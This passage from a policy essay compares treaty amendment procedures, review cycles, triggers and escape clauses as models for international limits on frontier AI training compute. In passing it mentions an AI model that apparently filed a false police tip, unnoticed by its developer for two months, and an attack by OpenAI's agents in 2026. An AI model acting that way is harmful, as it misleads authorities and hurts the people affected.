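2. The others have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting agree on one.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
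4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

IMO reports that such amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A government that objects in time is not bound, but other countries no longer have to recognize its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers, which may hurt its shipowners. Changes to the convention's main articles still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

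MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, works in much the same way. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), the period for objections can be as short as ten months, so an amendment can take effect 16 months after adoption. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage do. In one typical case, governments had until September 1, 2007, to object to changes in a scheme for inspecting oil tankers. None did, and the changes entered into force on March 1, 2008, according to the treaty record for *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*.

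When governments adopt an amendment to a MARPOL annex, they can decide to require explicit rather than tacit acceptance, an option that later became important. The amendment then needs formal approval from two-thirds of the parties, which must together hold at least half of the world's tonnage.

### Shipping's Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft amendment to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the emissions intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries cut their shipping emissions. Members planned to adopt the amendment that October, and tacit acceptance would have brought it into force in 2027.

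The United States, which had not attended the April meeting, campaigned against the plan over the summer. At the October meeting, some governments proposed explicit acceptance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began just after the tacit acceptance period. With explicit acceptance, the framework might have entered into force much later, after some of its deadlines had passed, or not at all.

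Members never voted on the procedure, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 29 members abstaining or absent (King & Spalding, *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*). China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus, which had all supported the framework in April, abstained (CIMAC, *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*).

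Adoption would have needed two-thirds of the votes, or 71 if the same 106 countries had taken part. The 49 that wanted to go ahead were well short of that, though some that voted to wait might have supported the framework if forced to choose. Even after a narrow win, states with more than half of the registered tonnage could have overturned the vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

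A year later, the members were further from agreement. They had planned to resume the adjourned session on December 4, 2026, but did not. A working group had just ended without a text, and several delegations now argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not include mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). The United States reportedly threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of countries that supported the framework (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026).

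The regular committee met that week and produced only a three-page outline for a new text. The outline leaves the emissions targets open and would let companies that miss them invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

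IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement. That is a reasonable concern, since the IMO relies on governments to enforce its conventions. But the case shows that tacit acceptance is limited, because it shortens only the period after adoption. It may even make adoption harder for a controversial rule. A government that can decline to ratify has less reason to fight over the text than one that would be bound if it stayed silent, which has to stop the rule before adoption or object openly.

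### Chemical weapons and health rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a more encouraging example among hostile states. Its schedules list the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not listed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made its own proposal.

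Under Article XV of the convention, a change to the schedules needs no ratification. If the executive council recommends a change, it is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party does object, a conference of all the parties decides. The conference adopted both sets of additions by consensus on November 27, 2019, and they took effect on June 7, 2020. These were the first changes to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997.

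That was 27 months after the attack, but using Novichoks as weapons was illegal throughout because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could work the same way, with a general duty in the main text to prevent certain dangers and a schedule of specific models or abilities that require reporting and inspection. The general duty would then cover a new kind of system even before it was added to the schedule.

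The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, allow individual states to opt out of amendments. In June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted amendments that included a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". Most countries had until July 19, 2025, to reject them and would otherwise be bound. The United States rejected them on July 18, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty. Although it was already leaving the World Health Organization, it would have been bound without the rejection. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September.

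The procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | How a change can fail | Can one state stay out? | Shortest time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | No two-thirds majority, or no majority in one of the two groups | No, except by leaving the treaty | About 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Too few states ratify | Yes, by not ratifying | Depends on ratification |
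| SOLAS technical amendment | More than a third of parties object, or those with half of world tonnage | Yes, by objecting | 18 months |
| MARPOL annex amendment, by tacit acceptance | A third of parties object, or those with half of world tonnage | Yes, by objecting | 16 months |
| Chemical weapons schedule change | A party objects and the conference does not approve | No, except by leaving the treaty | About 6 months |
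| 2024 health amendments | No majority in the assembly | Yes, by rejecting | About 12 months after notice |

An opt-out makes a rule easier to adopt, but it also helps important states avoid it. An agreement on outbreak reporting is still worth having without one large country. But if either the United States or China were not bound by a limit on frontier AI, the limit would achieve much less, and the other country might refuse to keep it. A procedure like the Montreal adjustments, which binds every party, is therefore a better model than the health regulations for the most demanding AI obligations.

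### Which AI rules could go in a schedule?

An adjustable schedule suits rules that have a number or a list in them and whose purpose stays the same when the number changes.

| Rule | Adjust or amend? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which developers must report a run | Adjust | A lower level covers more developers but adds no new kind of duty |
| List of capability tests and the scores that count as a trigger | Adjust | Tests go out of date quickly |
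| Security standard for model weights | Adjust | Methods of attack change, while the duty to guard the weights does not |
| Ceiling on training compute | Adjust, within a range fixed in the treaty | The cost of a large cut could be enormous |
| Limits on how companies use trained models | Amend | This regulates a different activity |
| Inspections in new kinds of places | Amend | States would be giving up more secrecy than they had agreed to |
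| Payments into a common fund | Amend | Legislatures usually insist on controlling public money |

The compute ceiling is the hardest case because changing a single number, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, could stop a country's developers from training any new frontier model. The CFC phase-out is a precedent for an adjustment that large. However, the shipping talks suggest that governments that expect to lose a lot will dispute whether the quick procedure applies, so negotiators should settle that question in the treaty.

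Slow adjustment is also a problem for the ceiling. At the same tenfold rate, a limit proposed today should be about 15 times lower by the time a 14-month adjustment takes effect. This is another reason to have the ceiling halve automatically every year, with votes only on whether to change the rate. The 1987 protocol also used a schedule of falling limits.

Adjustments would also complement triggers, because the parties could use them to keep the trigger levels and tests up to date.

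### How far does the ozone analogy hold?

The largest difference is the availability of substitutes. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical provided it. Chemical companies could therefore give up CFCs and sell the replacements, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. With frontier AI, customers often want the same ability that makes a model dangerous. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders or attackers. Narrower systems might replace general ones for some purposes, but a company that expects to profit by building the most capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

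Industry support is therefore less secure. Some AI companies have called for limits that would bind their competitors too, and shipowners took a similar position at the IMO. According to Gao, the International Chamber of Shipping was disappointed by the lack of a deal in December 2026 and said companies urgently needed regulatory certainty to invest. Shipowners' support was not enough to overcome American and Saudi opposition. Support from the leading AI companies would help, but might matter less than whether their governments saw AI as a source of national power.

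Trade measures may carry over to AI better. The Montreal Protocol's parties banned imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment extended such bans to newly listed chemicals, and treated a state that had not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. A state that stayed outside an amendment therefore lost trade with the parties that had joined it. AI states could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that rejected a stricter rule, and the small number of chip manufacturers would make such a ban easier to apply. The ban would have less effect on China, which already faces American restrictions on chip exports and is building its own industry.

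It also helped that developing countries had ten extra years to comply and that the London Amendment set up a fund to cover their agreed additional costs. A similar fund under an AI treaty could pay for testing laboratories and monitoring equipment in poorer countries, but it would not compensate a leading AI power for halting its largest projects.

Voting would be difficult because so few countries have frontier developers. Suppose a treaty has 40 parties. State A has 60% of their combined AI computing capacity, state B has 20%, and the other 38 share the rest.

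| Rule for tightening a limit | Can A block it alone? | Can B block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of parties, with half of total capacity (as in 1987) | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds of parties, with a majority among AI powers (A and B) and among the rest (as in 1990) | Yes | Yes |
| The limit tightens unless two-thirds of parties, with two-thirds of capacity, vote to stop it | No | No |

B would be unlikely to join under the first rule, since A and the smaller states could outvote it but no majority could bind A. The second treats the rivals equally but lets either prevent any change. The third avoids both problems. Governments accepted a version of it for the 50% cut in CFCs, but they knew the size and date of that cut when they signed. Two AI powers might accept automatic tightening on similar terms, but probably not if other states could choose how far the limit would fall.

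### Limits on delegation

National constitutions also restrict how much a treaty body can decide. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group asked a US federal appeals court to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide. The court refused, holding that such decisions were not domestic law. It thought that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing legislative power to an international body. The ruling concerned exemptions, not an adjustment, but an American company would probably raise the same objection to an adjusted compute ceiling.

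Congress had already avoided much of this problem for ozone. Section 606 of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic phase-out of a chemical if the parties to the protocol adopt a faster schedule for it. The faster schedule gets its domestic legal force from an American statute, which Congress can repeal.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could require each state to pass a law of this kind before the treaty takes effect there. The law might require the national regulator to apply any adjusted ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days, as long as no single adjustment lowered the ceiling more than tenfold. The legislature would have to approve any ceiling below 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers would then know the strictest limit they were accepting, although the parties could reach it within two years if algorithms improved quickly enough.

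## Do scheduled reviews or event triggers tighten rules sooner?

A quick voting procedure helps only once something starts it. That may be a scheduled review or an observation, such as a test result or an accident, that meets a trigger.

### How long a danger waits for a review

If a danger is equally likely to appear at any point between two reviews, the next review will come half an interval later on average, which is 30 months on a five-year cycle. In that time, an indicator that doubles every three months, as AI models' scores for choosing experiments recently have, would double ten times.

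| Time between reviews | Average wait | Growth if the indicator doubles every 3 months | Growth if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30 months | 1,024-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 12 months | 16-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 year | 6 months | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |

The parties must then agree on a new rule and apply it. The Montreal Protocol's Vienna adjustments took effect eight months after adoption. Adding eight months to the five-year cycle's average wait of 30 months gives an average delay of 38 months, in which the faster indicator would grow about 6,500-fold and the slower one 19-fold.

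A trigger can be much quicker than a scheduled review. If testers examine models every three months, a panel has 21 days to reject their finding, and developers have 14 days to comply, the average delay is under three months. In that time, even the faster indicator would not quite double.

This comparison makes the trigger look faster than it is, because it leaves out the time spent negotiating the response and assumes that someone identified the danger in advance. A review can also deal with a danger before it arrives if the parties see it coming, so the 30-month wait applies only to dangers they did not foresee.

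### The Paris ratchet

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the best-known treaty with a ratchet, a rule or expectation that each revision of a commitment is at least as strict as the last. Every five years, each country must submit a new, stricter pledge to limit its greenhouse gas emissions. Governments also assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". The first ended in 2023 and was meant to inform the pledges due in 2025, which set targets for 2035. No one can make a country raise its pledge if the stocktake shows that the combined pledges are too weak.

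Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement that had submitted pledges by the deadline of February 10, 2025. IISD's *15 of 195 parties to Paris Agreement meet deadline* counted 15. The countries that missed the deadline produce 83% of global emissions. By late September, 63 countries had submitted or announced a pledge, according to Dunne and Nam (2025), in *Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges*. China was among them, promising to cut emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. By October 2026, about two-thirds of countries had submitted a pledge. The United States had met the deadline but then left the agreement.

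The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world will warm by 2100. In 2019 it projected 3.2°C even if countries kept their pledges, according to Scoop's *UN emissions report*. The latest projections are lower, but the new round of pledges accounts for little of the drop.

| UNEP report | Warming if countries keep their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
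| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

About a third of the apparent improvement in 2025 came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another third, according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 projection was worse because UNEP counted that withdrawal and revised its estimates of past emissions. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) adds that the pledges submitted since the previous report had a negligible effect. The projection that assumes countries keep their pledges is therefore back within the range UNEP gave before most countries had submitted new ones.

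The treaty has also passed what flood planners would call a tipping point. UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that countries can no longer avoid temporarily exceeding 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. UNEP therefore began measuring the shortfall against a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Even counting pledges that depend on international support, the shortfall for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of emissions a year, compared with 25 billion under the old scenario. UNEP published both figures, which shows that the lower one results from the change of scenario rather than progress by countries.

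### Did the ratchet or cheap solar power lower the projections?

The fall in projected warming from 3.2°C to 2.6°C between the 2019 and 2026 reports is substantial, even allowing for changes in method. UNEP has credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But technology also advanced faster than forecasters expected. Since 2015, renewable generating capacity has grown at three times the forecast rate, and solar power at seven times.

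These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. Subsidies created a market for solar panels, mass production made them cheaper, and cheap panels made it easier for governments to promise cuts. UNEP finds that climate policies reduce emissions, but this doesn't show that the ratchet does, since a government may subsidize solar power to build an industry or import less fuel. Forecasters in 2015 already knew about the first pledges, so growth far beyond their forecasts probably owes more to falling prices and national industrial policy than to the treaty. The ratchet may have contributed by making governments and investors expect stricter rules, but the warming projections can't show how much.

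Technical progress would weaken a fixed limit on AI training compute, because more efficient training methods would let developers build more capable models within the same limit. In climate policy, progress such as cheaper solar panels helps a country meet its target even if nobody tightens it. An AI ratchet that worked as well as the Paris one would therefore produce worse results.

### Reviews that end without agreement

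Under the Paris Agreement, a country that submits a weak pledge can't stop others from submitting strong ones. Reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), held about every five years, are more fragile because the parties adopt conclusions by consensus, so a single party can block them. The treaty, in force since 1970, bars most of its 191 parties from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges the five recognized nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

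The last three NPT reviews failed, each over a different dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. After four weeks of talks, the conference president decided not to put the draft forward (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

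Adopting the draft would not have tightened the rules much. It had shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the lost passages, which concerned no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to the New START arms treaty, and human control over nuclear weapons. When many parties must all agree, the text tends to shrink to what the most reluctant will accept.

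The parties could not even agree to improve the reviews. The draft would have introduced structured discussions of the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct. The United States proposed adopting the section on reviews separately, but Russia, China and Iran blocked such a procedural decision, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

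The risk of failure lengthens the wait considerably. If reviews are *T* years apart and each has a probability *q* of reaching agreement, the average wait for a successful one is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

If reviews are held every five years (*T*) and always succeed (*q* = 100%), the average wait is 2.5 years. Three of the seven NPT review conferences since 1995 produced consensus decisions (1995, 2000 and 2010), which the 2026 text would have reaffirmed, according to Kimball (2026) in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. At that success rate, the average wait is about nine years. The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which may be too optimistic. The next conference is due in 2031, 21 years after the last consensus.

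When an NPT review fails, the treaty's existing obligations stay in force. This protects the treaty, but it also means that members risk little by blocking new obligations. Regular reviews can work, as they do under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can vote to tighten limits after each expert assessment. Much of the NPT's trouble therefore seems to come from its consensus rule and the hostility among its members, not from reviewing the treaty on a schedule.

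### After Chernobyl

Disasters can produce agreement much faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and Soviet authorities announced the accident two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires states to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states can request and provide help. The notification convention entered into force that October and the assistance convention the following February.

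This was an improvised reaction, because nobody had agreed before the explosion that an accident would lead to new rules. Its speed is encouraging, but the negotiators had two advantages. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985. The negotiators also chose the least demanding obligations. Telling neighboring countries about an accident is much easier than rebuilding a reactor. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not enter into force until October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion.

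The notification convention contains a trigger, since a qualifying accident in the future would activate a duty that states have already accepted. In this case, a disaster produced the political will for a trigger. AI negotiators could also seek agreement on a trigger after a first disaster, provided that the disaster is survivable and someone has a draft ready.

### The WHO's emergency declarations

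The World Health Organization (WHO) has a trigger that countries agreed on in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare an international emergency when an outbreak is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general makes the decision with advice from a committee of experts.

Uganda confirmed two cases of Ebola on May 15 and 16, 2026, both in people who had traveled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's director-general declared an emergency on May 17, a day after the second case was confirmed. It was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the committee, which met two days later and agreed (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

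Earlier declarations were slower and more contentious. In 2014 the WHO took more than four months after reporting Ebola in Guinea to declare an emergency, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. During the next large outbreak, in Congo, the committee advised against a declaration at three meetings before supporting one in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. In January 2020 it was divided over COVID-19, and the declaration came a week later. In 2022 its members disagreed about mpox, and the director-general declared an emergency without their agreement. The criteria leave so much to judgment that decisions under the same rules have taken anywhere from one day to almost a year.

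Even the quick declaration of 2026 came late in the epidemic. Congo's Ituri province already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, because the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. Faster decisions can't recover time lost to poor monitoring, and the same would be true of an AI treaty if developers took two months to notice what their models had done, as Anthropic did with the false police tip.

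The response also mattered more than the declaration. When the committee commended Uganda for rapidly controlling the virus, the country had detected no new cases since July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The same declaration covered Congo, but the epidemic there kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17, and lists insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The declaration may still have helped, since nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone without it.

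A declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments may ignore. That is probably one reason governments let a single official decide whether to issue one. An AI trigger that stopped valuable training runs would need a more elaborate procedure, so it might fire more slowly.

### Combining the two

In a treaty with both scheduled reviews and event triggers, the reviews cover the dangers that the triggers miss, so how much each contributes depends on how many dangerous developments the triggers catch.

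Suppose that event triggers catch 70% of cases, with a delay of three months. Half of the missed cases cause an incident serious enough to justify an early review, which meets within a month if the treaty allows it. The other half wait for the next scheduled review. Assume also that every review succeeds and that its decision takes effect eight months later.

| Design | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Five-year reviews | 38 months |
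| Annual reviews | 14 months |
| Triggers and five-year reviews | 13.5 months |
| Triggers, five-year reviews and early reviews | 9 months |
| Triggers and annual reviews | 6 months |
| Triggers, annual reviews and early reviews | 5.5 months |

On these invented figures, adding triggers to a five-year review cycle reduces delay about as much as switching to annual reviews. Most of the delay that remains with triggers comes from the 30% of developments they miss, so more frequent reviews would help far more than faster triggers. The triggers would be more useful if annual reviews often ended in deadlock.

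Early reviews suit incidents for which nobody has prepared a response, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary meeting, so the parties can set a low threshold for this trigger. They should also set a deadline for the review. The nuclear safety convention of the 1990s allows extraordinary meetings. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, its parties agreed to hold one, but they scheduled it for August 2012. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to strengthen the convention, but in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

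A treaty can deal with deadlock through a default rule, agreed in advance, that takes effect if the parties miss a review or can't agree at one. The rule needs to cover postponed reviews too, because otherwise a party could avoid it by delaying the meeting.

The choice of default changes who benefits from blocking a decision. Suppose the limit on training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, and one state wants to keep it while another wants 10²⁵. If the old limit continues by default, the first state can get what it wants by refusing to agree, and if the limit falls to 10²⁵ by default, the second state can do the same. A default of about 3 × 10²⁵ gives neither state everything it wants, but each may prefer it to any change that would help the other. The default will then often become the rule, so negotiators should design it as carefully as the original limit.

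A treaty could combine these provisions as follows.

| What happens | What the parties do | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| The annual review falls due | Vote on limits, tests and trigger levels | The compute limit halves |
| A model meets an agreed trigger | Apply the prepared obligation | The obligation continues until its release condition is met |
| A serious incident matches no trigger | Meet within 30 days | The developer may not expand use of the model for 90 days |

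The default in the last row has to be general because nobody will have foreseen the danger. It is also temporary, which limits the harm it does if the incident proves minor. Ninety days may not be enough to understand what went wrong, but it gives the parties time to negotiate a specific rule while the developer also has a reason to want one.

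## What happens when a trigger fires and a party refuses?

A default rule settles what a treaty requires when its parties deadlock, but a government can still refuse to comply. No court or police force can make a major power stop a training run. Whether it complies depends mainly on what it expects to gain and lose by refusing.

### Why a good promise becomes costly to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the problem in 1977 with a flood plain. A government that wants to keep houses off the plain can announce that it will never build flood defenses there. But people build anyway, because they can foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will make more sense for the government than keeping its word.

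A promise to halt AI development has the same weakness. A state signs when the halt is a distant possibility and its promise secures a matching one from a rival, but once the trigger fires, the state has to leave an expensive model idle. Capability triggers make this especially hard because they fire when a model has become more capable, which is often when it is worth most to its owner. The government may also have changed since the treaty was signed. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, give the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples of this risk.

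A simple model of repeated dealings shows when a state will comply. It does so if

*g* < *p* + *c* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*),

where *g* is the one-time gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the penalty, *c* is what cooperation is worth to the state each year, and *δ* is the value it places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. The last term adds up all future years of cooperation, which the state would lose if the others stopped cooperating for good.

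Suppose cooperation is worth $20 billion a year, the penalty is $30 billion and *δ* is 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth $180 billion, and the state will comply as long as it would gain less than $210 billion by cheating. It would therefore comply if the gain were $100 billion.

A fast AI lead could undermine this in two ways. The state might think there is a 20% chance each year that AI will upset the balance of power and end the agreement whatever the state does, which lowers the effective *δ* to 0.72. Or it might think there is a 60% chance that cheating would put it so far ahead that nobody could punish it, which removes 60% of the expected loss.

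| Situation | Expected penalty | Expected loss of future cooperation | State complies if the gain is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rivalry | $30 billion | $180 billion | $210 billion |
| Agreement may end anyway | $30 billion | $51 billion | $81 billion |
| Cheating may put the state beyond punishment | $12 billion | $72 billion | $84 billion |
| Both | $12 billion | $21 billion | $33 billion |

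Either change is enough to make a gain of $100 billion worth taking. But the danger to the state itself should be subtracted from that gain. A government that thought it might lose control of the model would value the gain less, and might halt even without a treaty. Refusal is most likely when a government accepts that the trigger has fired but doubts that the danger is real.

### Why a way out can keep states in

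An escape clause lets a party lawfully suspend an obligation in stated circumstances. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such a clause can make an agreement last longer. In their model, two governments agree on low trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will later press for protection. If the agreement has no escape clause, a government that faces exceptional pressure breaks it, and cooperation ends. If it has one, the government can raise its barriers for a while, accept a publicly visible penalty, and then return to compliance.

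The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose a state in the stable rivalry above would gain $100 billion by breaking the rule in most years, but $250 billion in an exceptional one.

| Price of an escape | Ordinary year | Exceptional year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Escapes | Escapes |
| $150 billion | Complies | Escapes, pays and returns |
| $300 billion | Complies | Breaks the agreement |

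At the middle price, the state keeps the rule when it can and otherwise pays to remain in the agreement. At the low price, it never keeps the rule. At the high price, it would rather leave the agreement, and lose the $210 billion the agreement is worth to it, than pay.

Requiring a payment also reduces the need to judge excuses. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies trade agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Outsiders can't easily verify such pressure, but they can see whether a government has paid. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other members.

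Critics usually object that loose escape clauses empty the obligation, and Rosendorff and Milner agree that this happens when using the clause carries little penalty. World trade rules offered several ways out, with different penalties. A country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Antidumping duties, which a country imposes on imports it considers unfairly cheap, required no compensation. Countries had used the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. American petitioners brought 92 cases under the domestic version of the main clause between 1975 and 1990, and only 13 industries won protection. The figures cover different places and periods, but they fit the prediction that states will use the exit with the smallest penalty. If an AI treaty penalized use of its emergency clause but not of its "national security"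 exception, states would in practice use only the exception.

The governments Rosendorff and Milner describe can return to cooperation after using an escape clause because they can lower a tariff again. But a state that used one to train a stronger AI model would still have the model afterwards. This may be one reason to keep escape clauses out of arms control; Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles had none. An AI escape clause should therefore cover only actions that a state can largely undo. It might let a government use a restricted model for 60 days to repel a cyberattack on its hospitals, but not to train a successor.

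### Agreements that expire

States can also limit their exposure by signing for a fixed period. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, describes limited duration as insurance against events that change what an agreement is worth, and finds that it becomes more useful as uncertainty grows. In negotiating the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, Latin American exporters wanted to lock in their large quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. They agreed to set quotas for a limited time and then renegotiate. A leading AI state and one that expects to catch up would have a similar disagreement over compute limits.

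Renegotiation works only if the parties have learned something in the meantime. Koremenos's earlier *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001) adds that noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes it harder to learn how the agreement is working. A very short AI treaty might therefore expire before anyone could tell whether it had reduced the danger.

Compliance also weakens as a treaty's end date approaches, because the parties have less future cooperation to lose. In the stable example, with five years left, the penalty and the remaining cooperation are together worth $104 billion, just enough to deter a state from cheating to gain $100 billion. With four years left, they are worth $92 billion, so the state will cheat. Its rival may cheat first if it foresees this. The parties should therefore renew the treaty well before it expires.

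### Europe's deficit rules

The European Union has had triggers for government borrowing since the 1990s. A deficit above 3% of GDP can start a procedure that ends in sanctions. The Stability and Growth Pact, which Germany did most to promote, set deadlines for each step.

Germany and France were among the first to test the EU's deficit rules. The EU's finance ministers, meeting as the Council, found an excessive deficit in Germany on January 21, 2003, and in France on June 3. That autumn the European Commission concluded that neither had done enough. On November 25 it asked the Council to give both countries formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

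The notice needed a two-thirds majority of the weighted votes of the euro countries, excluding the country concerned. But France and Germany could vote on each other's cases. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) attributes the failure of the vote largely to mutual support among countries that had broken the limit or expected to. The ministers then suspended both procedures. They kept the Commission's proposed 2005 deadline for compliance and asked for slightly smaller cuts than it had, so the dispute was mostly about whether to bring sanctions closer.

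The Commission sued and won only in part. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the ministers' conclusions because the ministers had rewritten the procedure without a new Commission proposal. But the court held that a failed vote is not a decision, so nobody can ask the court to annul it. Ministers could no longer formally suspend the procedure as they liked, but they could still stall it by failing to reach a majority.

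In 2011 the EU changed its voting rule on fines so that a Commission recommendation stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it. On July 12, 2016, the Council found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action to reduce its deficit, which triggered sanctions under this rule. The fine was in principle 0.2% of GDP, but the Commission could recommend canceling it. The Commission did so on July 27, and the Council let the recommendation stand on August 8, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*. Auf dem Brinke (2016) noted in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* that no country had ever paid one. The reform had made fines hard for the Council to block, but the Commission could still choose not to propose them.

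The EU has also used escape clauses. On March 20, 2020, the European Commission activated a general escape clause for the pandemic, according to its *Jobs and economy during coronavirus pandemic*. A year later, the Commission expected to end the clause as of 2023, but it lasted until the end of 2023.

A second clause covers individual countries. On July 8, 2025, the Council of the EU (2025) activated it for 15 members so they could spend more on defense. A country qualifies if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its finances and the extra borrowing doesn't endanger those finances in the medium term. The Council must also set a time limit. The extra spending can reach 1.5% of GDP a year through 2028. By October 2026, 18 of the 27 members were using the clause (Heimberger's *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*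 (2026)), and Italy had asked to become the 19th. The EU had also widened the clause that year to cover some energy spending, within the same ceiling (Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026)).

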